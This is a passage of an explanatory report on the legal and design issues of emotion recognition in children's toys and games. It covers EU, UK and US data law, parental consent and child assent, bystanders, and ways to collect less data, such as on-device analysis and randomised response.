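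The GDPR gives stricter protection to "special categories" of data, which include health data and some biometric data. It counts the results of technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics as biometric data only if those results allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Biometric data gets the stricter protection only when an organisation processes it to uniquely identify someone.

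A game that checks faces for frustration without recognising the players handles ordinary personal data. A robot that recognises which child is speaking, as Miko's policy describes, handles special-category data. European and US law differ most over a face or voice template that a company could use for recognition but doesn't. The template is a biometric identifier in the United States, but in the EU and the UK it is ordinary personal data unless it reveals other sensitive information.

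### When a mood reveals health

Under the GDPR, health data includes data about mental health. One "sad" label after a lost race reveals nothing about a child's health, but months of "anxious" labels in a report to parents might. The Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly in three cases about sensitive facts that people could deduce from other data.

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to publish declarations naming their spouse or partner. It held that the names were special-category data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from them. In 2023, in a case about how Meta, the owner of Facebook, collected data on its users' visits to other websites, the court held that data revealing a sensitive trait has special protection even if the information is wrong or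 the company did not mean to obtain it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even when the medicines needed no prescription and the buyer might have been ordering for someone else.

The Meta ruling matters most for emotion recognition, because under it a company could not escape the stricter rules by showing that its anxiety detector was unreliable, or by saying that it was only trying to make the game more fun. However, none of the three cases involved emotion labels, and the court has not said how closely data must be linked to a person's health to count as health data. Anger can be a symptom of a disorder, but if that were enough, almost any record of a child's behaviour would be health data. The argument for calling emotional readings health data is much stronger for a game designed for autistic children, or for a toy whose maker advertises the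 early detection of anxiety.

Court of Justice rulings from 2021 onwards do not bind UK courts, though judges may take them into account. The UK regulator's guidance has focused on how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. The maker of a toy that warns parents about anxiety would be drawing the inference deliberately. The maker of a game that adjusts its difficulty when a child scowls would have a better argument in the UK than in the EU that it was not handling health data.

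### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its amendments to the AI Act have become law, but its amendments to the GDPR have not, so the GDPR definitions described here still apply. The member states agreed their negotiating position on data protection on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

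White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data, data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Companies could then have argued more easily that coded emotion labels were outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council kept the existing definition, but its text would clarify when a person is identifiable and how the law treats coded data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The final wording could therefore still affect emotion labels without names.

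When the Commission published its proposal, it left the definition of sensitive data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). A leaked earlier draft would have limited most of the special categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone much of the case law on deducing such traits from other data.

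One of two new exceptions that could affect toys and games would allow biometric checks of a person's identity when that person has sole control of the means of checking. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed it in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. The exception might cover a toy that checks a voiceprint stored on the toy, but it is doubtful that a six-year-old has "sole control" of a toy that a parent set up and a company updates. A later draft would permit such checks only where necessary and proportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

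The other exception concerns sensitive data that companies handle incidentally while developing or operating AI. According to a Council of the EU paper, it would apply only if the company does not aim to process such data. It might cover training recordings in which a child happens to have a stammer, but it would not cover a toy designed to detect anxiety. The draft that Agence Europe describes would also exclude data collected through "prompts" when a company is developing AI, which might include what a child says to a chatbot toy.

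### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The AI Act defines biometric data almost as the GDPR does, but does not require that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Software that labels a face "angry" fits this definition even if it cannot tell one child from another.

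The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader because the Act also covers systems that use such data for purposes other than identification. The guidelines give the example of a call centre that analyses customers' voices for happiness or anger, where it makes no difference whether the system is meant to identify the customer. Facial expressions, posture, voice and the way a person types can all supply biometric data.

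Under the guidelines, detecting an expression becomes emotion recognition only when the system infers an emotion from it. They give the example of a television broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera, which would be emotion recognition only if the broadcaster concluded from the smiles that the presenters were happy. Similarly, a game could use a smile as a control that makes a character jump without recognizing emotion. If the game treats the smile as a sign of enjoyment and offers more of the same level, it is inferring an emotion.

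Barrett and colleagues made the same distinction between a scowl and anger. The draft guidelines cite the limited reliability of emotion recognition as a reason for regulating it. But the legal distinction depends on what a company intends its software to do, so two games could run the same smile detector and only one of them would be an emotion recognition system. A company could not avoid the rules by renaming the output, because the guidelines treat finding an "angry attitude" as finding anger.

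The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. A game that detected drooping eyelids and suggested bedtime would therefore be outside the definition, while one that tried to detect boredom would probably be inside it. Typed text is not biometric data when software analyses only its content or tone. A toy that responds only to the words "I'm sad" is probably also outside the definition, but one that detects sadness in the tone of voice is inside it.

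One example in the draft guidelines, which closely resembles the prototype of Kozlov and colleagues, is a system that tracks players' posture, faces and gaze to measure excitement, anger, frustration and amusement so that a company can improve its game. The Commission classes it as high-risk, the AI Act's category for systems that are legal but subject to strict duties. The aim of improving the game does not exempt it. A smartwatch that monitors mood is not exempt either, even if it shows the results only to the user, which suggests that on-device processing alone would not take a game outside the Act.

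Under the Act, some systems on the high-risk list don't count as high-risk if they pose little risk, but those that profile people always do. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A game that builds up a record of what frustrates each child would be profiling them.

The draft EU guidelines on high-risk AI systems are not binding, but market regulators will probably treat them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The strict duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Separate provisions ban some uses of emotion recognition, mainly in workplaces and schools.

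### Five kinds of data under the three regimes

The AI Act's definition of biometric data covers only personal data, but a picture of a child's face will normally be personal data while the software analyses it. Deleting the account number afterwards does not undo that analysis. The Act therefore regulates the system, while COPPA and the GDPR mostly regulate the data.

The table assumes that the child is under 13 and that each item reaches the company over the internet. The FTC has not ruled directly on emotion labels, so the COPPA entries for them give the most likely reading of the rule.

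| Data | COPPA (US) | GDPR (EU and UK) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video of the child | Personal information | Personal data; special category if the company uses it for biometric identification or it reveals health | Source of biometric data; the Act's emotion rules apply once software infers feelings from it |
| Facial template | Personal information, as a biometric identifier, even if the company never uses it for recognition | Personal data; special category if the company uses it to identify the child uniquely | Biometric data; the emotion rules apply only if software infers feelings from it |
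| Emotion label with account ID | Probably personal information "concerning the child", if the account includes a listed identifier | Personal data; special category if it reveals health | Output of an emotion recognition system, which is high-risk |
| Emotion label without any ID | Probably not personal information | Personal data if someone could realistically link it to the child | The system is still an emotion recognition system |
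| Averages over many players | Not personal information, though the recordings behind them are | Not personal data if nobody can single out a child, though the data behind them may be | The system is still an emotion recognition system if it infers individual players' feelings to produce the averages |

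## Consent from parents, children and bystanders

A company usually needs permission to collect a child's legally protected data, and a parent gives that permission if the child is young. Permission is valid when the person giving it knows what they are agreeing to, can refuse without penalty, agrees to a specific purpose and can withdraw later. These conditions suit events with a clear beginning and end, such as an operation or a research interview, better than they suit emotion monitoring, which continues for as long as the child plays.

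### One click, a year of readings

If software labels a child's emotions every second for an hour of play a day, it will produce about 1.3 million labels in a year. A parent may have agreed to all of them with one click when they first got the game. Few parents can picture what software will infer from months of recordings, even if they understand what a camera records. The company may not know either, because it can run a newer model on old data. Josh Golin, one of the experts whom McStay and Rosner interviewed, worried that a profile might label a child "prone to tantrums", which a parent who agreed to a livelier game is unlikely to have had in mind.

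Vague purposes make this worse. Embodied's stated aim of enhancing the interaction with Moxie could mean using a gentler tone of voice or giving the child a well-timed reason to keep playing.

Parents find it hardest to refuse consent once they have bought and opened the toy. Golin doubted that parents give informed consent when they download the app, by which point they already own the product and their child is excited about it. Families can also lose the use of the product if they refuse, as happened when Embodied disabled the robots of parents who withdrew consent.

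A parent who withdraws consent can stop new recordings and have the old ones deleted, but the company cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from them. To withdraw consent, the parent also has to remember that the monitoring is on.

### Verifiable parental consent in the United States

COPPA requires verifiable parental consent before a company collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The company must first send the parent a notice of what it will collect, how it will use the information, and who else will receive it and why. If it makes a material change to these practices, it must ask for consent again.

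The FTC's rule lists ways to check that consent comes from a parent, including a signed form, a card payment that alerts the account holder, a call with trained staff, and quiz questions that a 12-year-old could not answer. Another method compares the parent's photo ID with a picture of the parent's face, using facial recognition and then a human check, so consenting to analysis of a child's face might itself involve analysis of the parent's. Companies that do not disclose the child's information can use an email or text message with a follow-up step, which is easier but carries a higher risk that the child will answer instead. None of these methods checks whether the parent understood what the software would infer.

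A studio is still responsible for notifying parents and getting their consent when another company's software collects the data. The FTC alleged that the app for Apitor's robot toys included a third-party software kit that collected children's locations without notifying parents or getting their consent. Apitor settled and agreed to take steps to comply. The same principle would apply to a game that includes a ready-made emotion-reading kit.

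The games industry would like to ask parents for consent less often. The Entertainment Software Association, its US trade body, told the FTC that parents are confused when a publisher asks for consent they have already given to the console's platform. It suggested that parents could give consent when they set up the child's account. A coalition of state attorneys general said one advantage would be that parents would hand over identifying documents less often. Opponents feared that parents would not know which company was getting what. The FTC made no change. For emotion reading, the opponents have the better case, because nobody setting up a console can know what each later game will infer.

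### Separate consent for sharing, and no forced extras

Since April 2026, companies have had to obtain separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing information for payment, for advertising or to train artificial intelligence is never integral. The parent must agree to the disclosure in a separate action from agreeing to the collection, and consent is invalid if the design misleads, manipulates or coerces the parent. Some commenters wanted companies to make the second request at a different time, while others warned of "consent fatigue". The FTC allows companies to ask at the start or later, for example when the child reaches a feature that shares data.

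The separate consent requirement applies only to disclosure, so a company that trains its own emotion model on children's recordings needs consent for that use but not a separate one. Disclosure to suppliers that only support the service's internal operations is exempt. This exemption probably covers a supplier that returns an emotion label and keeps nothing, but not one that builds up a history of each child's moods, because the rule generally bars suppliers from using such data "to amass a profile on a specific individual".

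Even with a parent's consent, COPPA also bars a company from making a child's participation in a game depend on disclosing more personal information than is reasonably necessary to play. A racing game can run without detecting whether the player is frustrated, so a studio should not be able to lock out children whose parents refuse emotion reading.

The answer is less clear for a robot whose selling point is responding to feelings, because its maker could argue that emotion reading is the activity. The FTC considered defining "activity" but decided against it. kidSAFE, an FTC-approved certification programme, said that companies already judge, feature by feature, what is necessary. Under that approach, the maker of a talking robot would have to show why storytelling or a maths game requires reading the child's mood.

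Parents may review the information collected from their child at any time, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The company may then end the service, subject to the same limit on what information it can require for play.

### Whether the voice exception covers emotion

COPPA has an exception that lets a voice-controlled toy answer a child without a parent's prior consent. Under the FTC's rule, the exception applies when a company records the child's voice, collects no other personal information and uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request. The company must not disclose the recording and must delete it immediately after responding.

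A camera game cannot use this exception, which covers audio only. kidSAFE asked the FTC to extend it to facial images that a company uses briefly and then deletes, such as a photo turned into a cartoon avatar. The FTC answered that it did not have enough evidence to do so.

Voice analysis is harder to decide. Suppose a child says "tell me a story", and the toy detects sadness in the child's tone, picks a gentle story and deletes the recording. The company could argue that it used the recording only to respond to the request.

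The history of the exception counts against that argument. The FTC intended it to be consistent with its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), which covered recordings used "solely as a replacement for written words". A typed request for a story carries no tone of voice, so analyzing a child's tone does more than replace typing. The policy also barred any other use of the recording before deletion, such as profiling. The law firm Fenwick warned in *FTC's New COPPA Guidance on Recording Children's Voices* that even using recordings to improve a toy's responses might have fallen outside the policy.

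The final rule does not repeat the words about replacing written text, so a court might read it more generously. Still, most emotion monitoring would not meet the rule's terms. A toy that listens between requests is not responding to a request, and saving "sad" to an account or a parent's report is another purpose, even if the company deletes the sound. A guessing game is the most likely to qualify for the exception. If a child asks the toy to guess a mood from the voice, and the toy answers and then deletes the recording and the guess, the analysis is the response to the child's request. The company would still have to describe the practice in its online notice, but would not have to send that notice to the parent.

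### Consent and its alternatives in the EU and the UK

The GDPR defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The regulation requires reasonable efforts to check a parent's identity, given the available technology, but does not list methods for doing so. The age at which children can consent for themselves varies between countries. Eva Lievens, an expert on children's rights, told McStay and Rosner that governments had justified their choices by pointing to contract law, COPPA or a neighbouring country, and almost never to child development.

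Consent is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data, and the parental-consent rule applies only when a company relies on consent. If another ground were available, the company could analyse a child's mood without asking the parent.

A company might argue that it has a legal ground for processing the data because it needs them to perform its contract with the customer. Damian Clifford, a legal specialist in emotional AI, told McStay and Rosner that this argument might become plausible when emotion reading is built into the service. He also doubted that consent to such processing is freely given. European regulators interpret the contract ground narrowly and do not generally accept it for improving a service, which rules out much of what designers want from emotion labels.

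Another possible ground is "legitimate interests", under which a company weighs its own aims against the person's rights. Valerie Verdoodt, a researcher in children's rights and data protection law, thought companies would struggle to use it because children's interests weigh more heavily than adults'. She concluded that consent "appears to be the only legal basis". Her argument is strong for a company that stores months of readings, but weaker for a console that adjusts the difficulty once and immediately discards the label. If the readings reveal a child's health, neither contract nor legitimate interests is enough on its own, and a toy maker would in practice need explicit consent.

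The UK's Children's Code applies whichever legal ground a company chooses. Under its standard on connected toys, companies should give clear information at the point of sale and during set-up, and include a feature, such as a light, that shows when the toy is collecting data. They should also plan for several users of different ages. According to McStay and Rosner, the UK regulator says customers should be able to read the privacy information online without buying the device first. That would let a parent refuse before the child has seen the toy.

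### What parents told researchers

Few surveys have asked parents directly about emotion reading. Alongside their 13 expert interviews, McStay and Rosner surveyed 1,000 UK parents online in February 2020 through the polling company ICM Unlimited, which used a demographically representative sample. The first question was about toys, and most of the others were about a watch or similar wearable that would tell parents whether their child was happy, stressed, angry or sad.

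| What parents considered | Comfortable or agree | Uncomfortable or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions | 30% | 48% |
| A wearable that reports the child's emotional state to the parent | 43% | 37% |
| It would help me with my parenting | 43% | 29% |
| It would help me understand and bond with my children | 43% | 30% |
| It is intrusive | 59% | 14% |
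| I don't know what I'd do with the information | 42% | 26% |
| I would be concerned about who has access to the data | 80% | 8% |
| Toy companies that read emotions have a duty to report suspected abuse, self-harm or severe distress | 54% | 16% |

Parents were more comfortable with the wearable than with the toys. McStay and Rosner suspected this was because people were used to wearables that track the body. The wording may also have mattered, because the wearable question specified that the parent would receive the readings, while the toy question did not specify who would see them. The survey did not explain the technology or how unreliable it is, so the answers show how parents react to the idea and might change if they knew the error rates.

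Parents also ranked seven ways of telling them about data collection. A notice on the box did best, with 30% ranking it first. Signs in the shop were ranked last by 28%. McStay and Rosner recommended notices on the box, though they thought some respondents might have tired of ranking. Golin expected the industry to fight such notices because they would hurt sales. Verdoodt doubted that shops could give customers everything the GDPR requires before a purchase.

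### The case for protecting parents too

McStay and Rosner argued that parents need protection as well as children. Consent law relies on parents to be careful guardians, but their interviewees described parents as tired, anxious and short of information. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, expected companies to market emotion sensing first to worn-out parents whose child would not sleep or calm down. Pamela Pavliscak, a technology consultant with misgivings about many uses of emotional AI, admitted that as a sleep-deprived parent she "would totally go for that". Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital rights, said that a parent might misread data on a child's stress.

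Parents may also fear being bad parents, because choosing not to track their children's moods can look like neglect if other families do it. McStay and Rosner asked regulators to scrutinise sales tactics that exploit guilt. McStay predicted in *New report time! 'Emotional AI and Children'* that emotion sensing would become widespread "with little fanfare", which would leave parents no obvious moment to decide about it.

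The evidence for this argument comes mostly from expert testimony. The survey did not test whether guilt or tiredness affects what parents buy. But it found that 43% of parents expected the wearable to help them, while 42% did not know what they would do with its information, so hope may be part of why parents buy such a product.

Newer surveys cover AI toys in general. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports that more than eight in ten parents were concerned about toys collecting their children's personal information, based on a nationally representative US survey of 1,004 parents of children aged eight and under in December 2025. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that only 19% in the same survey said they would like the toys to act as companions. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026),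 from BSI, the UK's national standards body, covers a survey of 1,000 UK parents of children up to 16. Three quarters worried that internet-connected AI toys would expose their child to unwanted content or data risks, yet half had bought their child an AI toy or learning device. 72% wanted clearer information on whether products meet safety or security requirements. BSI certifies connected products, so it stands to benefit from this demand.

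### When the parent receives the report

The parent who agrees to emotion monitoring is often also the person who will read the results. Parents may want the toy to reassure them, explain a tantrum or show them what a moody ten-year-old is feeling, and the child may not share those reasons for agreeing. The law does little to separate the two roles. COPPA gives parents the right to see the personal information collected from their child, which would usually include a mood log that the company keeps on the child's account.

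Letting parents read the emotion log can be good for the child. Radesky thought the details of growing up should be remembered only by the child, the family and others who can make real meaning of them. A parent who knows the child can interpret a "sad" label far better than a company can. But if the software mistakes concentration for anger, the child may have to answer for anger they did not feel. A child who knows that a parent will read the log may also perform for the camera, or stop using the toy to work through feelings about that parent.

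The conflict is sharpest when the parent causes the distress. An abusive parent could learn from a mood report how the child behaves when alone, and that parent's consent would make the collection lawful. A duty to alert the authorities, which 54% of the parents in the UK survey supported, would bypass that parent. However, McStay and Rosner warned that unreliable readings would produce false alarms and missed cases where mistakes do the most damage.

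Letting the child see the report is a partial remedy. Under the UK's Children's Code, a service that lets parents monitor a child's online activity should give the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored. A game could go further by showing the child each report, in words the child understands, before the parent sees it, and letting the child add a note such as "I was only pretending".

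### The child's own yes and no

COPPA requires consent from the parent and has no separate role for the child's agreement, while research ethics does give it a role. US federal rules on research define assent as a child's active agreement, so a child who only fails to object has not assented. Ethics boards consider children's age, maturity and state of mind when deciding which of them can assent. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main statement of research ethics, says that researchers should respect the dissent of a person who cannot legally consent.

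In *The Peer Data Labelling System (PDLS)*, Parsonage, Horton and Read had pupils at a UK secondary school log whether a classmate at a computer seemed engaged in the task. The webcam footage became training data for software that might one day make the same judgement. The researchers obtained written consent from the school, from parents or carers, and from the pupils, who could withdraw their data afterwards even if everyone had agreed to its use. Each pupil could therefore overrule the adults' permission, though a pupil may still find it hard to refuse a school.

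The researchers also asked a group of 11- and 12-year-olds how accepting they would be of a system that monitored their engagement in class. The average was about 6.5 out of 10. Individual scores ran from 3 to 10, and eight of the 21 pupils who answered gave 5 or less, which a company could easily miss if it reported only the average.

What a child can agree to depends on what the child understands. Radesky told McStay and Rosner that young children take things at face value and have limited awareness of their own emotions, let alone of data collection. For *Toys That Listen* (2017), McReynolds and colleagues watched children aged 6 to 10 play with two internet-connected talking toys and found that the children often didn't know other people might hear what they told the toy. Older children understand more, but their understanding is still incomplete. For *Digital by Default* (2020), Stoilova,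 Livingstone and Nandagiri held focus groups with 169 UK children aged 11 to 16. The children thought of privacy mainly as choosing what to tell other people, so they misunderstood how organisations collect data and draw inferences from it.

A talking toy can make it even harder for a child to choose freely. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) cites research suggesting that children may over-trust generative AI and find it authoritative and emotionally safe. If a robot that a child loves asks for permission to watch, the child may say yes to please it.

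An explanation has to match the child's age. A four-year-old can grasp that the toy is looking when a light is on. A seven-year-old can watch a short clip of themselves and see that the game recorded it. It is easier to show children that a game guesses their emotions than to explain it, so the game might guess the child's mood, get it wrong and let the child correct it. These are design suggestions that companies should test with children. Verdoodt similarly argued that companies developing such toys should listen to children, because the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard.

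### A stop that a child can use

A stop control lets a child dissent during play. A menu in a parent's app doesn't help a five-year-old who suddenly feels watched, so the control needs to be on the toy or the screen, be usable without reading and take effect at once. A physical shutter is better than a software setting, since testers have found a toy that took photographs even with the setting off.

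When a child stops the monitoring, the game should carry on with the same levels and rewards, or the child will learn that choosing privacy means losing points. No character should plead with the child to turn the camera back on. Young children often refuse with their bodies, so the game should also treat a hand over the lens or a turned back as a refusal. Pretend play will cause some false stops, such as when a child shouts "stop looking at me!" at a dragon, but the game will lose only a few readings. The monitoring should stay off until the child turns it back on, and the parent should not get an alert.

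### People who never agreed

A friend who walks into the room during a game has not consented to being recorded, and the host's parents cannot consent for them. COPPA requires consent from the parent of the child whose information the company collects, so the company needs permission from a visiting eight-year-old's own parents. COPPA does not cover adults, but some US states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. The GDPR protects bystanders of all ages. Its exemption for purely household activity lets a family film a birthday party, but does not cover the company that receives the footage.

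Fairplay warns that AI toys may overhear private family conversations. Companies such as Miko leave it to families to tell other people about the recording, but parents cannot realistically get legal permission from another family every time a child brings someone home.

To avoid reading bystanders' emotions, a game could analyse only the player, but it would normally need a facial template to tell which face is the player's, which brings more sensitive data and stricter rules. It can avoid the template by counting faces without recognising them and pausing the emotion reading whenever it detects more than one. Sound is harder because a sibling can talk from off camera, and Gabbo sometimes confused parent and child even when they were playing together. A microphone that works only while the child holds a button would reduce the problem, but it would also rule out continuous voice monitoring.

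### How much parental choice should settle

Defenders of parental choice can reply that people who propose these safeguards underrate families. Parents already decide what their children eat, which doctor they see and how much television they watch, and they know their child better than any regulator does. A ban would take the decision away from the families that might gain most, such as those whose child struggles to say what is wrong. Some experts whom McStay and Rosner interviewed saw possible benefits of this kind. Lievens imagined such toys cheering up lonely children in hospital, and Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum thought they might help children learn to calm themselves.

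Research with parents also suggests that no single approach suits every family. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) reports interviews with ten US parents of children aged 4 to 15. The parents' views of what was appropriate depended on how much control the child kept, what protections the parent had and the family's circumstances. Ten interviews cannot show how common each view is, but they are evidence against treating parents as uniformly careless or fearful.

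Parental consent works best when the parent can understand the product, can refuse without losing it, and is deciding only for their own family. A console that adjusts the difficulty and keeps no data comes close to meeting these conditions. Consent works badly for a product that stores mood histories, shares them or records other people's children, because the parent cannot foresee the consequences and some of them fall on people who have no say. Respect for families is also a reason to give parents real options, since a parent who must accept every use of the data or return the toy has little choice.

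### A consent flow for a camera game

A dancing game for eight-year-olds might use the camera to follow the player's arms and legs, and the studio might also want to read the player's face. A single "I agree" button would combine five decisions that parents may reasonably answer differently. It would be better to ask about each decision separately and set every option after the first to "no" by default.

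| Decision | What the studio asks | Who decides, and when | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing | May the console track the child's movements? No picture leaves the console. | The parent, from the box and again at set-up | The child plays with a controller |
| Emotion reading | May the game guess from the child's face whether a song is too hard? | The parent, after trying the game; then the child, at the start of each session | The game adjusts the difficulty from the score |
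| Storage | May the studio keep the guesses for 30 days so that the family can look back at them? | The parent, with the child | The guesses disappear when the session ends |
| Sharing | May the studio send the guesses to a named research company? | The parent, through a separate verified consent | Nothing changes in the game |
| AI training | May the studio use clips of the child's face to improve its software? | The parent and the child, after seeing a sample clip | Nothing changes in the game |

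This flow is stricter than COPPA, under which one consent could cover emotion reading, storage and the studio's own AI training if the notice described them all. It is closer to the GDPR, which expects people to be able to consent to each purpose separately. COPPA would still require a separate verified consent before the studio sent the clips to another company for AI training, and the studio could not use the simple email or text method to verify consent for any sharing.

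Either the parent or the child can refuse emotion reading or AI training, and that refusal is final. Emotion reading pauses when a second face appears. If the studio later wants to detect boredom as well as frustration, it asks for consent again. On the AI training screen, the studio states plainly that it can delete the clips on request but may not be able to remove what the software has learned from them.

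Parents who receive five consent requests may tire and agree to all of them, a problem commenters raised with the FTC as "consent fatigue." Spacing out the requests would help, but making fewer of them would help more. A studio that neither shares the data nor trains software on it needs to make only three.

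## Collecting less and deleting sooner

A studio that collects less data needs to ask for fewer permissions and exposes less if its data are stolen. Data minimisation is a legal rule, but in practice engineers apply it when they decide which data leave the child's device, in how much detail, and how long to keep them.

### An hour of play in five designs

The prototype of Kozlov and colleagues gives its emotion network one greyscale picture of the face each second, measuring 48 by 48 pixels. An hour of play yields 3,600 pictures of 2,304 pixels each, or about 8.3 million pixel values. The network turns each picture into seven emotion scores, which makes 25,200 scores an hour. Averaging each emotion's scores over the hour leaves seven numbers. A company could build a game around any of these amounts of data. The table assumes a facial template of 128 numbers, a common length.

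| What leaves the child's device | Values in an hour | What the company could learn | Can it tie the data to the child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the face | 8.3 million | Anything that present or future software can infer from a face | Yes, from the face alone |
| A facial template each second | 460,800 | Which child is playing, and roughly what the child looks like | Yes, from the template alone |
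| Emotion scores | 25,200 | A guess at the child's mood, second by second | Yes, if it has an account, a device number or matching login times |
| A session summary | 7 | A guess at the average mood | Yes, in the same ways |
| Nothing | 0 | Nothing about the child's mood | No |

Streaming video is the most intrusive design, even when it is reduced to small face images totalling 8.3 million values an hour. One second of uncompressed colour video from a high-definition webcam holds about 83 million values, ten times as many as that whole hour, and it also shows the bedroom and anyone else in it. Cropping the picture on the device removes most of this, but a relative would probably recognise the child even at 48 pixels.

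Templates take up less space than video, but smaller data isn't necessarily less intrusive. The 25,200 scores contain only guesses about one hour, while a single template of 128 numbers could let software recognize the same child months later. A template doesn't fully conceal the face either. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai, Cao, Yuen and Jain trained a network to rebuild faces from templates. On a standard set of photographs, the recognition system matched the rebuilt face to the original photograph about 95% of the time, and to a different photograph of the same person about 58% of the time. A game that only measures whether a level is too hard doesn't need templates.

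Emotion scores contain no face, but data without a name can sometimes still identify a person. Nair and colleagues (2023) studied more than 50,000 players of the virtual reality game Beat Saber. After training on about five minutes of each player's head and hand movements, their software could identify the right player among the whole group 94% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement. Emotion scores carry much less detail than movement data, so they would probably identify children less well, but the company will usually have the child's account number anyway.

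A session summary removes the timeline, so a designer could not tell from the boy's averages for the fighting game when he smiled, and a parent could not tell what upset him. But seven numbers a day for a year amount to a mood diary, and a slow rise in "sad" might suggest something about a child's health.

The least intrusive design analyses the child's face on the device, changes the game if necessary and discards both the picture and the scores. It can also infer fewer emotions. Adjusting a game's difficulty requires an estimate of whether the child is frustrated, but not scores for disgust or surprise, and it may require data from only the last half-minute.

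### What on-device processing does not guarantee

On-device processing protects a child only if the results also stay on the device. The Moxie robot analysed video on the device but sent the "facial expression datapoints" to the company. Miko told the US broadcaster NPR, in a story republished by OPB, that it never sends visual data to the cloud. Its robots also have a physical shutter over the camera.

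Families also depend on the software staying as it was when they bought the toy. A company that can update the toy remotely can change what it sends, and so can an intruder with the same access, but a shutter will still block the camera after a bad update.

Outsiders can check some of these promises by recording a toy's network traffic, as the two US senators' staff did with a Miko 3. Encryption may hide the content of the messages but not their size. An hour of scores would be roughly 25 to 100 kilobytes, so a toy that uploaded many megabytes during silent play would be sending something other than scores. Seven averages would be easy to hide among the toy's other messages, so an outsider would have to rely on an inspection of the software.

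### Learning about players in general

A designer who wants to know whether a level frustrates players needs only a figure for the whole group, not a record of each player. Randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, can supply that figure. At the end of the level, each console tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the console reports truthfully whether the software detected frustration. If tails, the console tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

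A console that detected frustration will then report "yes" 75% of the time, and one that didn't will report "yes" 25% of the time, so a "yes" is weak evidence about any one child. Across the whole group, the expected share of "yes" reports is 25% plus half the share of consoles that detected frustration. If 40% report "yes", the software detected frustration in about 30% of players.

This estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points with 10,000 players and about 19 points with 100, so the method suits large studios better than small ones. Each console should report only once per level, because the random answers would average out if a child's console reported repeatedly. The method also does not correct wrong labels, which would still be included in the total.

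### Estimating excitement from the game itself

A studio may be able to do without the camera. Makantasis, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *The Pixels and Sounds of Emotion*, estimated players' arousal from only the game's images and sounds. Arousal here means intensity of feeling, from boredom or calm to tension or excitement.

The researchers used four short games: a shooter, a maze game, a car race and a horror game. Between 14 and 25 people played each one, usually twice. After each round, the players watched a recording of their own game and turned a wheel up or down to show how intense it had felt from moment to moment. The researchers cut the recordings into half-second pieces, shrank the pictures and converted them to greyscale. They then trained a neural network to predict whether each piece was above or below the average intensity for that recording, and tested it on recordings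 left out of the training.

For the shooter, the maze and the race, the network's accuracy averaged about 82% to 83%. That was roughly 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common answer in the shooter and the maze, and 20 points better in the race. Most of the information came from the pictures, and adding sound improved accuracy by only one to three points. For the horror game, the network did no better than guessing. The screen was dark, there were few sound effects, and the researchers thought fear built up too slowly for the method to catch. A second version, which compared two pieces and picked the more intense, reached about 60% there, where guessing would give 50%.

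Several choices make the results look better than they are. The best figures leave out moments when arousal was close to average, which cut the race data from 4,925 pieces to 711. The researchers also removed 15 of 155 recordings because the players' ratings differed too much from the typical pattern, but a child who is calm when most players are excited might be the one a parent or designer wants to notice. Most people played twice, so the network had often trained on another recording of the player it was being tested on.

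The network may also have learned more about the game than about the player. Everyone played the same level, and in the maze game the network gave the clock a lot of weight, so it could have learned that people tend to get excited as time runs out. This would help privacy, because the software would estimate how a typical player feels at that point without observing the particular child. It would also make the software a poor way to find out whether one child is distressed.

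Other limits matter for children's games. All the players were adults, aged 19 to 55, and no round lasted more than three minutes. Arousal does not distinguish delight from fear. Makantasis and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, so a studio would need some children to play and rate its own. It would not have to film their faces, though, and the finished model could run without observing any other child. The network has about 65,000 adjustable values, so it is small enough to run on a phone.

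### Counting mistakes and asking the child

A game already records many signs of difficulty, such as failed attempts, time spent on a level, requests for hints and when the player gives up. Pedersen and colleagues, whose earlier work Makantasis and colleagues cite, used features of the level and how people played, including how often they died, to predict what players of a Super Mario game said they felt. These measures describe events rather than feelings, but an event such as a fifth failed jump may be all a designer needs to adjust difficulty.

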